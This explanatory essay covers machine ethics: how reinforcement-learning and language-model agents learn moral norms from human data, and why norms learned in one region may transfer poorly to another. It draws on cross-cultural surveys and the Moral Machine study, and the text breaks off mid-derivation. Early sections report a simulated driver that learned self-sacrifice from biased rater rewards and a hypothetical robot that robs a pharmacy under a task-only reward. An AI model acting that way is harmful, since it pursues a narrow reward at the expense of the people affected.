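# Why a machine-ethics agent trained on one region's data may fail in another, and how much regional data would be needed

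## How does a machine learn moral behaviour from human data?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically towards people and other machines. A machine-ethics agent is a program built or trained to respect moral norms when it chooses actions. Examples include a delivery robot that steers around a child in its path and a chatbot that declines to help with a fraud. Some designers write the norms by hand as rules, while others have the program learn them from people in particular places.

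A norm is a group's shared expectation about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. Talking loudly is fine in a park but rude in a library, so the useful unit is often one behaviour in one situation, called a situated norm. Norms also vary between groups. Teaching material from Maricopa Community Colleges lists dancing, eating beef and letting men cook for women as things that seem normal in the West but immoral to some other cultures. Here, a region means the population whose norms are in question, which in most data is a country but can be a smaller group or one that crosses borders.

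A statement about a norm can be descriptive or prescriptive. A descriptive statement is about what people approve or disapprove of, such as "most people in this town think it rude to bargain in a restaurant", while a prescriptive statement is about how people ought to act. This old philosophical distinction, usually credited to David Hume, matters here because human data provides only descriptions. If a program that has learned the town's opinions is put in charge of a robot waiter, the robot acts on a description of those opinions as though it were a prescription.

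*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) reports on a simulated driver that was supposed to follow utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. The agent learned from human raters' scores of its choices. The raters tended to reward apparent heroism over good outcomes, so the agent learned to sacrifice itself. The paper concludes that the model learned ethics "as humans practice it, not as philosophers define it". An agent could plausibly learn preferences specific to its raters' country in the same way.

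### Three kinds of moral data

Researchers draw on observed behaviour, on people's judgments of written cases, and on surveys.

Observed behaviour is a record of what people did, such as the routes they walked, how they drove and whom they stopped to help. It is easy to collect in bulk, and it captures norms nobody would think to write down. It also mixes moral behaviour with habit, convenience and compliance with local traffic law, and nothing in the record distinguishes them.

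With written cases, a researcher describes a situation ("killing a bear to save a child") and asks people whether the act is all right. This method can cover situations that cameras rarely record, and people state directly whether they approve. But somebody has to think up the cases, usually in their own language and from their own experience, and what people approve of on paper may differ from what they do.

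Surveys put the same questions to a sample of the population. The best known is the World Values Survey, which is run repeatedly in many countries and which researchers widely use to test and train models. Its questions are broad. One is how far divorce is justifiable, and the answer is little help to a robot waiter. But surveys provide a deliberate sample of a country's people, which the other two kinds of data usually lack.

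### Rewards, and what they leave out

Much of the work on agents that act, as opposed to programs that only give opinions, uses reinforcement learning. The agent finds itself in some state, picks an action, lands in a new state and receives a number. The rule that supplies the number is the reward function. Through trial and error the agent arrives at a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and it adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones, so the quantity to maximise is

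$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number below one, sets how fast future rewards lose weight.

An agent ignores whatever its reward function omits. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) gives the example of a robot that robs a pharmacy because its designer rewarded it only for getting the drug. The designer could add penalties for robbery, for pushing past an injured person, and so on, but nobody can list every such case in advance.

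So most attempts to make these agents ethical alter the reward more generally. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work published before January 2024 and sorts it by the part of the learning system that each paper changed. Twenty-two papers changed the reward function, and eight, the next largest group, changed the policy. Sorting the papers by ethical theory proved difficult because most did not explicitly state which ethics the agent was meant to follow. Thirteen papers based their standard on the values of human experts or raters. Designers who don't state which ethics an agent is learning are unlikely to have asked whether people in another country share it.

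### Ethics shaping, step by step

Wu and Lin's method, ethics shaping, makes the dependence on one population unusually easy to see. The designer writes a reward for the task alone, and the method adds rewards or penalties according to how the agent's choices differ from what most people do.

An alternative to ethics shaping is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour the reward function they seem to be following. It normally requires recordings of people doing the robot's task well, whereas ethics shaping can use recordings of people doing anything. For example, a designer could use ethics shaping to train a shopping robot with footage of people wandering around a commercial district, which is much easier to get than footage of many people shopping in one supermarket.

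The first step is to build a human policy out of the recordings. Each recorded action counts as one vote for that action in that state. Write $\Delta_{s,a}$ for the votes for action $a$ in state $s$, shifted so that the votes in each state average zero. Wu and Lin's formula multiplies a power of $C$ by a power of $1-C$, and because the shifted votes sum to zero it reduces to

$$P_H(a\mid s)=\frac{k^{\Delta_{s,a}}}{\sum_b k^{\Delta_{s,b}}},\qquad k=\frac{C}{1-C},$$

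where $C$ is the confidence placed in any single vote. Wu and Lin set it to 0.95.

In this formula, $k$ equals 19 when $C=0.95$, so each extra vote by which one action leads another multiplies the odds by 19. Suppose the recordings show ten diners looking at a restaurant bill, of whom six pay the listed price and four bargain. Paying leads by two votes, so the odds in its favour are 19 squared, or 361 to 1, and the human policy gives it a probability of 99.7%. This happens because the formula assumes that each state has exactly one best action and estimates the probability that a given action is the best one, not the share of people who take it. The formula therefore turns data from a divided population into a nearly unanimous policy, and more recordings of the same divided population make that policy more extreme.

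Next comes the agent's own policy, $P_Q$. While it learns, the agent keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward it can expect from each action. A standard formula turns these estimates into probabilities, with higher probabilities for actions that promise more. The method then measures the gap between the two policies in that state with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_a P_Q(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{P_Q(a\mid s)}{P_H(a\mid s)},$$

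which is zero when the policies match and grows as they separate.

A gap alone does not show that anything moral is at stake, since people and robots may simply be going to different places. Two thresholds deal with this. The lower one, $\tau_n$, sits close to zero and the upper one, $\tau_p$, is a high probability. The shaping term is

$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if } P_Q(a\mid s)>P_H(a\mid s)\ \text{and}\ P_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n,\\[2pt] +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q(a\mid s)<P_H(a\mid s)\ \text{and}\ P_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

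If the agent is inclined to do something that people almost never do, it receives a penalty. If it is disinclined to do something that people almost always do, it receives a reward for doing it. In between, the method makes no correction. The designer sets the weight of each correction with the constants $c_n$ and $c_p$, and the agent learns from the sum $R+H$.

In the earlier example, six of ten diners pay and four bargain, and the human policy gives bargaining a probability of about 0.3%. With a lower threshold of 1%, the correction for an agent that would bargain half the time is a penalty of about 2.25 times $c_n$. If two more of the ten diners bargain in another region, making six who bargain and four who pay, the human policy there gives bargaining a probability of 99.7%, and the same formula rewards the agent for bargaining.

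### Babies on a grid

Wu and Lin tested the method on three small simulated tasks. In the first, Grab a Milk, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid and has to reach a carton of milk in the opposite corner. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square, but hurts a quiet baby by doing the same. Neither affects the task reward, which is 20 points for reaching the milk and minus one point for every other move. The shortest routes take 18 steps, and all 48,620 of them earn the same task reward.

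With ethics shaping, the robot learned to cross fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, and it settled on a policy about as quickly as before. It even comforted more babies than the "humans" did. Wu and Lin attribute this to how reinforcement learning passes rewards back along a route, which lets the agent plan a detour where a person would only react to an adjacent baby.

No humans took part in producing Wu and Lin's "human data". They generated it by rule, using a simulated walker that moved at random, except that it avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones, each with 95% probability. They generated the data for the two driving tasks in the same general way. In one of these tasks, the cars share the road with injured cats, and the rule made the simulated drivers prioritise avoiding the cats over avoiding other cars. That ranking is fairly debatable, and the agent had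 no way to question it. The experiments are good evidence that ethics shaping can carry a norm from data into behaviour. But because the researchers wrote the norm into the data themselves, the experiments don't show whether real recordings contain it, or whether people elsewhere share it.

Wu and Lin fill that gap by explicitly assuming that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, and that it follows a universal code nearly everyone obeys. They limit the method to universal norms, such as helping the injured and not running over animals. The assumption is reasonable for these norms, and recordings from one place might well work for another. But the formula has no term for place, so it can't distinguish a universal norm from a local one. It applies the same two thresholds to restaurant bargaining as to hurting a baby, and if bargaining is rare where the recordings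 were made, the agent learns to avoid it everywhere.

The designer can account for changing norms by keeping only the most recent recordings for each state, so that when people drop a norm, the penalties attached to it fade. This works only if new recordings keep arriving from the population in which the agent operates.

### Learning from verdicts

Recorded actions are suitable training data for robots and cars. The moral data for language programs has mostly consisted of people's judgements about written cases, and the programs learn from it in stages.

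In pre-training, developers have a language model predict missing or upcoming words across an enormous collection of text, and adjust its internal settings when it guesses wrong. Nobody labels anything as right or wrong, but the model still learns a good deal about what the writers approved of. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as moral cases with verdicts attached. Chatbot developers commonly add a round of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from people's ratings of the answers. The self-sacrificing driver also learned this way. A region's norms can enter at any of these stages.

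*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early and influential dataset for measuring how well models predict ordinary moral judgments. It has over 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For the well-being section, they ranked scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US.

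Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, had several workers relabel each example, and threw out those on which the workers disagreed. The longer stories came from a forum on the discussion site Reddit where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguity within a population, but it does not filter out cases that nearly all Americans judge one way and nearly all people in another country judge the other way, because people within each country agree.

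Hendrycks and colleagues made one check outside the three countries, in which Indian annotators matched the official answers on 93.9% of the commonsense test cases. They took the shortfall as a sign of some disagreement across cultures, and wrote that the dataset would be better if it captured the values of more communities. The figure is hard to interpret. Some of the missing 6% is presumably carelessness, which any group of annotators would show. But the dataset already excluded divisive topics, so 93.9% probably overstates how often the two populations agree about moral questions in general. For comparison, the best model of the time scored 90.4% on the same cases, and 63.4% on a version the researchers had filtered to be harder.

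Delphi went beyond measuring moral judgment to producing it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built it to take a situation described in plain English and return a short verdict. For example, it rates helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. The researchers started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that others had already fine-tuned on common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments.

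The largest part of that bank came from a collection called Social Chemistry. Its situations came from two Reddit forums (one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly), the American advice column Dear Abby, and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers then wrote down the rule of thumb they thought applied. The source region therefore influenced both which situations were included and how they were judged. The published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the people who made the judgments as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the US.

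Within that population, Delphi's verdicts matched those of the crowdworkers on 92.8% of unseen examples, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model not trained on the bank. Delphi's accuracy with less training data is more relevant to how much data a region would need. With only 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, it already reached 86.9%, and the remaining million-odd added roughly six percentage points. This result is encouraging, but the base model had already been trained on a great deal of English text, and the test cases came from the same sources as the training cases. The result therefore does not show how well 1,400 judgments would work for a society that the base model's training text barely covers.

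Delphi's results are patchy outside the United States. Jiang and colleagues report that it rates greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, so naming a country can shift the verdict in the right direction. But it also rates eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. The researchers attribute this error to the system falling back on a default American judgment.

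In their 2021 paper, Delphi's developers say that it is meant to describe moral judgments, not to tell people or machines how they ought to act. They suggest that researchers could vary the pool of judges, from one country to the whole world, to see which moral views each pool shares. They leave it to society to decide whether machines should follow universal or local standards. This position is coherent, but a system that answers "it's wrong" sounds prescriptive, and critics objected to automating moral verdicts in this way. Other researchers had also begun to use Delphi's judgments to steer reinforcement learning agents in text-based games, so judgments meant as descriptions were helping to determine the agents' actions.

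Jiang and colleagues then focused mostly on prejudice. They tested whether Delphi would affirm basic human rights for 213 social and demographic groups, and it failed in 1.3% of cases. Delphi+, a version trained on extra judgments of queries the public had put to the original, failed in 0.7%. A hybrid version added ten general moral principles to catch absurdities such as approving of genocide if it creates jobs. Neither addition supplies the missing knowledge about left hands in Sri Lanka, and the published paper lists including diverse cultures as future work.

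Some more recent work has taken a different direction. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) were concerned about bias in Reddit data, so they used an American children's comic in which one boy always behaves well and the other badly. They recruited 150 crowdworkers, all from English-speaking countries, to say which social principle each scene upheld or broke. Even these annotators agreed only moderately, although the stories were written to make the lesson plain to a child. Al Nahian and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, choose the principles instead, and people checked its choices. This gives more consistent labels but makes it harder to tell whose judgment they reflect.

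Other researchers have studied the regional question directly, by training agents on the behaviour of two cultural groups and by testing language models against the norms of many societies. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, make the more modest request that people who build ethical tests for reinforcement learning agents state the cultural assumptions behind those tests. In Grab a Milk, those assumptions would include ranking a crying baby above a quick route to the fridge, which few people anywhere would dispute. The assumptions behind the tests with cats and cars would be more open to dispute.

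## How much do moral norms differ between societies, and how fast do they change?

Americans and other English speakers supplied most of the moral judgments in ETHICS and Delphi. How badly these judgments serve people elsewhere depends on how much, and in what ways, those people disagree with the annotators.

Suppose 90% of people in one country and 65% in another think passengers may eat on a bus. A robot conductor that follows the majority view will let passengers eat in both countries. If the figures are instead 60% and 40%, the gap is smaller, but the robot needs opposite rules in the two countries. This is a reversed verdict, meaning a case that most people in one region approve of and most people in another reject. Researchers usually report average distances between countries, which can be large without any reversed verdicts or small with many of them.

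### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

The broadest evidence on ordinary conduct comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The study surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. It covered 15 behaviours, such as arguing, crying or using a mobile phone, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview or a party, giving 150 situated norms. Each participant rated a random selection of these combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, so the average for one norm in one society comes from about 54 people.

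People around the world ranked the 150 combinations in much the same order. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, and Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad will probably find that the same everyday acts are acceptable there as at home. *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Mälardalen University's announcement of the results, gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people everywhere think is wrong at a funeral and fine on the street.

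The differences between societies follow a pattern. Moral Foundations Theory, an influential psychological theory, separates moral concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that hold a group together (loyalty, authority and purity). Eriksson and colleagues measured which kind a society puts first by giving people nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. The resulting score, which they call individualistic morality, ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden across the 71 societies in their main analysis.

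Societies that scored higher on the value scale were more permissive. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.28 in the average appropriateness rating, which predicts a difference of about 0.9 of a step on the six-step scale between Ethiopia and Sweden. The value score alone accounts for 57% of the variation between societies in overall permissiveness. The pattern varies by behaviour, with individualistic societies especially tolerant of acts that people consider vulgar and comparatively strict about acts that inconvenience others.

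People's reasons for disapproving varied much less between societies than their level of disapproval. Some participants judged whether someone objecting to each act would mainly call it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The researchers then split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, and found that the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for senselessness. In both halves, people associated kissing in a job interview with vulgarity, laughing out loud in a library with inconsiderateness, and reading a newspaper at the cinema with senselessness. So people in different societies largely see the same faults in the same acts, but disagree about how much each fault matters. Designers might therefore be able to reuse a model of the objections that an act raises and relearn only the weights for each region, although this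 survey did not test that.

Eriksson and colleagues do not count reversed verdicts, but their data can be used to predict where they are likely. They recoded the ratings to run from −2.5 to 2.5, with zero as the dividing line between inappropriate and appropriate. If an act with a worldwide average of 0.1 followed the general trend, its average would be about 0.5 in Sweden and −0.4 in Ethiopia. A shift of this size would not reverse the verdict on an act that nearly everyone condemns. Reversed verdicts in everyday life should therefore be concentrated among acts with a worldwide average near zero. These acts are a problem for Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, which exaggerates narrow majorities.

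The survey is also relevant to that method's penalties for rare behaviour. Across the 150 situated norms, how common people thought an act was correlated at 0.84 with how appropriate they thought it was, so rarity is generally a good guide to disapproval. But the link was weaker in less individualistic societies, where a penalty for rare behaviour would more often punish acts that people don't mind.

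The survey may understate the differences between societies. At least 55% of the participants were students (about a fifth did not give their status), and the average age was 27. *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), an announcement from the London School of Economics, describes research by Cindel White, Michael Muthukrishna and others, who found that more educated people across the world tend to hold values closer to Western ones. Students in Lagos and Stockholm may well resemble each other more than their grandparents do. However, Eriksson and colleagues found no significant difference between students and non-students on the value scale, and their national scores for related values correlated well (0.72 and 0.81) with those from representative surveys. These results support the ranking of societies more than the estimated distances between them, because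 the non-students were also a convenience sample, and nearly all of them took the survey online.

To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers also left out some of the most sensitive questions. In Saudi Arabia they asked nothing about kissing, and in Kuwait they asked nothing about kissing or flirting. These are presumably among the norms on which the two countries differ most from Sweden.

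### Twenty years of change

Twelve of the 15 behaviours, and all ten situations, came from a survey that Michele Gelfand and colleagues ran between 2000 and 2003. Eriksson and colleagues could therefore compare answers about 20 years apart in 26 societies, 22 of which were in their main analysis. The average rating barely changed, rising by 0.03 of a step after adjustment for age and gender, but ratings of particular behaviours changed a good deal more.

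| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies (of 22) where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
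| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

The change for crying is as large as the average difference between two societies two points apart on the value scale, which spans only 3.2 points. For that norm, data from the right country but the wrong decade could mislead an agent about as much as recent data from a society with fairly different values.

The researchers expected individualistic morality to be spreading, so they predicted that people would become stricter about inconsiderate acts and more relaxed about vulgar ones. Norms against inconsiderate acts did become stricter, but so did norms against vulgar ones. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of hurting others by offending them, and so object to it in public even when they don't mind it personally. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also give cursing as an example of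 a vulgar behaviour that became less acceptable, but its average rating rose slightly, so flirting is a better example.

The pattern of change across the 120 situated norms was very similar from society to society, so designers could use recent data from one region to estimate how outdated older data from another has become. Bargaining is one exception. Its average change was zero, but the standard deviation across societies was 0.36, so it became noticeably more acceptable in some places and less so in others. A designer with 20-year-old recordings of restaurant bargaining could not use the world average to judge whether they were outdated.

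Two surveys also can't show when the change took place. If it was steady, even the change for crying comes to less than 0.03 of a step a year, and a dataset would stay usable for a long time. If most of it happened in the last few years, data would go out of date much faster.

### Values that have moved apart

All of this concerns everyday behaviour. The World Values Survey covers more divisive subjects, and it is meant to use representative samples of adults instead of relying on students. Its results look quite different. Between 1981 and 2022, 406,185 people in 76 countries were asked the same 40 questions about values, and the countries moved further apart on 27 of them.

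Countries diverged most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. From the first round of the survey to the seventh, the spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% on prostitution and by 61% on euthanasia. Average support for liberal answers rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and stayed about level in Asia and Africa. Most of the widening came in the first five rounds, and the gaps have stayed about the same since.

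Such a trend can turn agreement between two societies into disagreement, as it did for Australia and Pakistan on divorce. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australians rated divorce 0.45 on average when they were first asked, and Pakistanis rated it 0.10, so both leaned against it. In the survey's latest figures, the averages are 0.74 for Australia and 0.15 for Pakistan. An agent trained on the early Australian answers would have been right about which way Pakistanis leaned, but one trained on the latest answers would be wrong. The two countries moved in opposite directions on whether obedience is an important quality in children. The share who said so fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

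Many social scientists once expected countries to adopt similar liberal values as they grew richer. This happened in the West but much less elsewhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over the same period, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half, and only the Canadian average moved clearly to the approving side.

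Neighbouring countries, however, have become more alike. Geographical closeness was only weakly associated with similar values in the survey's first round, and the association has since roughly doubled in strength. A designer with no data from a country may therefore do better with data from a neighbouring country than with data from an equally rich country on another continent, although countries with similar wealth still tend to have similar values.

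The two surveys are compatible because they cover different topics. People can agree about headphones at funerals and disagree about divorce. A robot waiter will mostly encounter norms of the first kind, which differ modestly between societies and have changed in similar ways across them. A chatbot that gives advice about marriage and children will encounter the second kind. On these topics, it is easier to find behavior that one society accepts and another condemns, and a Western developer's data has in some respects become less representative of the world than it was forty years ago.

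### Whom should a car spare?

The best-known attempt to measure how moral views on machine decisions differ is the Moral Machine, an online game. Researchers launched it in 2016 and later translated it into nine further languages. In the game, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player chooses between two outcomes. For example, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill three passengers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment*.

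The game varied nine features of the dilemmas. Six described the potential victims: whether they were human or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. Because the game combined these features at random, Awad and colleagues could work out how much each one changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over the other features.

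Worldwide, players strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which means that players choosing between the two spared the young about three times out of four. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women, the physically fit, people of high status and people crossing legally.

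Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players each by similarity of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and various territories with French ties. Eastern players had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status, while Southern players had a stronger one. Southern players also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. The clusters hardly differed on sparing pedestrians over passengers, or on sparing people who obey the law.

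This map can make countries look more different than they are. Before forming the clusters, the researchers standardised each preference, so a country's score showed only its distance from the average country. This is a normal step, but it removes what the countries have in common. In the raw figures, the advantage of young characters was mostly between 40 and 60 percentage points, so even in countries with a weaker preference for the young, players spared them about 70% of the time. Nearly all countries preferred to spare women. On single features, then, countries in the Moral Machine data differed greatly in the strength of their preferences but hardly ever had opposite ones.

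Differences of degree can still produce opposite verdicts when two preferences conflict. For example, people in two countries might all prefer to spare the young and the law-abiding, but in one country they care twice as much about age as about legality, and in the other it's the other way round. If they had to choose between a child crossing on a red light and an old man crossing legally, people in the first country would save the child and people in the second would save the old man. The same could happen with everyday norms, since people in different societies give different weights to the same objections.

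The weights also vary with countries' circumstances in ways that mostly make sense. Players from more individualistic countries more strongly preferred saving the larger group, and players from countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. The more a country differed from the United States in its World Values Survey answers, the more its players tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that general surveys can give a rough warning of where judgments about machines will diverge, though a correlation of that size leaves much of the variation unexplained.

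These numbers support only limited conclusions because the players were self-selected: they had internet access, came across a game about self-driving cars and wanted to play it. The number of players per country in the cluster analysis also varied widely, from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues concede that their samples may not match national populations and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. They reply that the clusters fit known cultural groupings, which would be surprising if the data were mostly noise, and that their players probably resemble the early buyers of driverless cars. This reply is reasonable, but the cars also endanger pedestrians who didn't choose to buy them, and players from different countries are probably more alike than the general populations of those countries.

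The other objection is to the forced choice. Every dilemma had exactly two outcomes, both certain, and the player always knew who was a child and who was a doctor, whereas real cars have to deal with probabilities. Players also had to pick a group even if they thought a car should ignore such characteristics. A German government commission on automated driving took that view in 2017, when it proposed prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. The game therefore measures which way people lean when they must choose, but provides little evidence about whether they think a machine should choose on those grounds.

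### Who finds a comment offensive?

Developers routinely train models on people's opinions of offensive language. Social media companies use these models to filter comments, and chatbot developers use them to keep answers civil. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues tested how much such labels depend on who provides them. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and had each person rate 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive to extremely offensive. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

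The average rating was highest in the region the researchers call Arab Culture (1.19) and in Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and differences in age, gender and social status did not explain the gaps. Individual countries differed more, with averages above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. China's low average may be partly due to its sample, which had an unusually large share of people between 30 and 50, but the regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

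Davani and colleagues gave half the participants a written definition of "offensive" to test whether regional differences arose because people understood the word differently. The differences shrank a little but remained significant, so developers probably can't standardise their labels just by giving better instructions. Part of the difference came from moral values, in particular how much people cared about avoiding harm to others and about purity.

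A gap of 0.4 on a five-point scale would be minor for most comments, but it can reverse a filter's decision on those near the developer's cut-off. If the filter removes everything with a score above 2, a comment that averages 2.2 in Cairo and 1.8 in Auckland is removed if the labels came from Cairo and stays up if they came from Auckland.

The design probably exaggerates the differences in some ways and understates them in others. Earlier annotators had tended to disagree about half the comments, so the set contains far more borderline material than an ordinary day's comments would. But participants all rated English text and had to report a high level of English, which excludes most people in Egypt, Brazil or China, perhaps including those whose reactions would have differed most from an American's. Many participants were also judging insults in a second language.

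The ratings also varied much more between individuals than between regions. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region, which affects how many people a regional sample needs. Regional differences can still cause problems, because averaging over many annotators from one place largely cancels out their individual quirks but not a leaning they share.

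Davani and colleagues then compared their participants' majority votes with the comments' original Jigsaw labels and with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates text for toxicity. Perspective's scores agreed best with the votes from Latin America and Arab Culture, and both the labels and the scores agreed least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suspect that this is because companies hire many of their annotators in poorer countries. They assume that mainly North American websites use Perspective's English model, so they single out its low agreement with North American participants as a concern. If they are right about the annotators, this complicates the usual worry about American bias, because a model may reflect the norms of a region where neither its developers nor its users live.

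### Common ground

The strongest case for shared morality comes from anthropology. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

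The researchers searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies, chosen to represent the range of human cultures, and extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Coders then decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 resulting observations, the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they could admire an open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid, although seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk normally approved of respecting property.

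This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that moral codes vary without limit. The sources covered societies from small hunter-gatherer bands to modern states, so the result can't be an effect of surveying students on the internet. But the method made positive results easier to get, because coders had to count the mere mention of a phrase such as "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and no evidence either way for the rest. Respect for property appeared in 90% of societies and fair division in only 15%, partly because Curry and colleagues did not count general praise of sharing.

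Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They replaced the human coders with a program that counts words associated with each of the seven morals, and again found most of the morals in most societies, with minor variation by region and by how people obtained their food. The larger sample helps, but word counts are a cruder measure than reading, since a passage can use words for courage or theft without making clear what the community thought of it. Both projects also depend on what ethnographers chose to record, and the accounts used in the earlier one were typically written in the 1960s.

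These universals are so general that they are compatible with all the differences above. We can infer from them that people approve of helping relatives and dividing things fairly, but not what people think of an official who gives a nephew a job. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, including nine in which family conflicted with group. They explain the Chuuk theft as a case in which admiration for boldness outweighed respect for property. Societies can share every principle and still reach opposite verdicts, as with the child and the old man in front of the car.

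The researchers' coding instructions list "adopting local conventions" as one way of helping one's group. So a machine that followed only the seven universal rules would still have to learn local conventions, such as which hand people eat with in Sri Lanka.

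## Why can more data from one region fail to help in another?

A designer whose agent gets table manners wrong in Sri Lanka might collect more training data. If the extra data comes from the United States, it will fix only some kinds of mistakes, depending on how the two regions differ.

Suppose each training example pairs a case with one person's verdict on it, approval or disapproval. Under covariate shift, the source and target regions present different mixtures of cases, but people in both would judge any given case the same way. Posterior drift means that the same cases occur in both regions but people judge them differently. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) lists both among the standard assumptions in this branch of statistics. Some statisticians call posterior drift "label shift".

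A delivery robot trained in a dry city has seldom encountered a puddle next to a crowded pavement. In a rainy city, it may splash people, although people in both cities think splashing is rude. This is covariate shift, and more data from the dry city would eventually help, because it sometimes rains there. By contrast, American data already includes many people eating with their left hands without anyone objecting, so adding more would only reinforce the mistake about Sri Lankan table manners.

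### A robot that bargains

In a simplified example, a shopping robot is trained by ethics shaping to do what most people do. It learns in a region where 95% of shoppers bargain, and its owner then moves it to one where 5% do. In both regions, shoppers who don't bargain pay the listed price.

Suppose the designer has 20 recordings from the source region, of which 19 show bargaining. Bargaining leads by 18 votes, and each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by 19, so the method calculates odds of about $10^{23}$ to 1 in favour of bargaining. A robot that is still undecided, and does each half the time, then receives a reward of about 26 times the constant $c_p$ when it bargains and a penalty of about 26 times $c_n$ when it pays. In the new region, it is still rewarded for bargaining, although 19 out of 20 local shoppers avoid it.

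More source data makes this worse. For the undecided robot, the gap between its own policy and the human one works out at

$$D\approx 1.325\,n-0.69,$$

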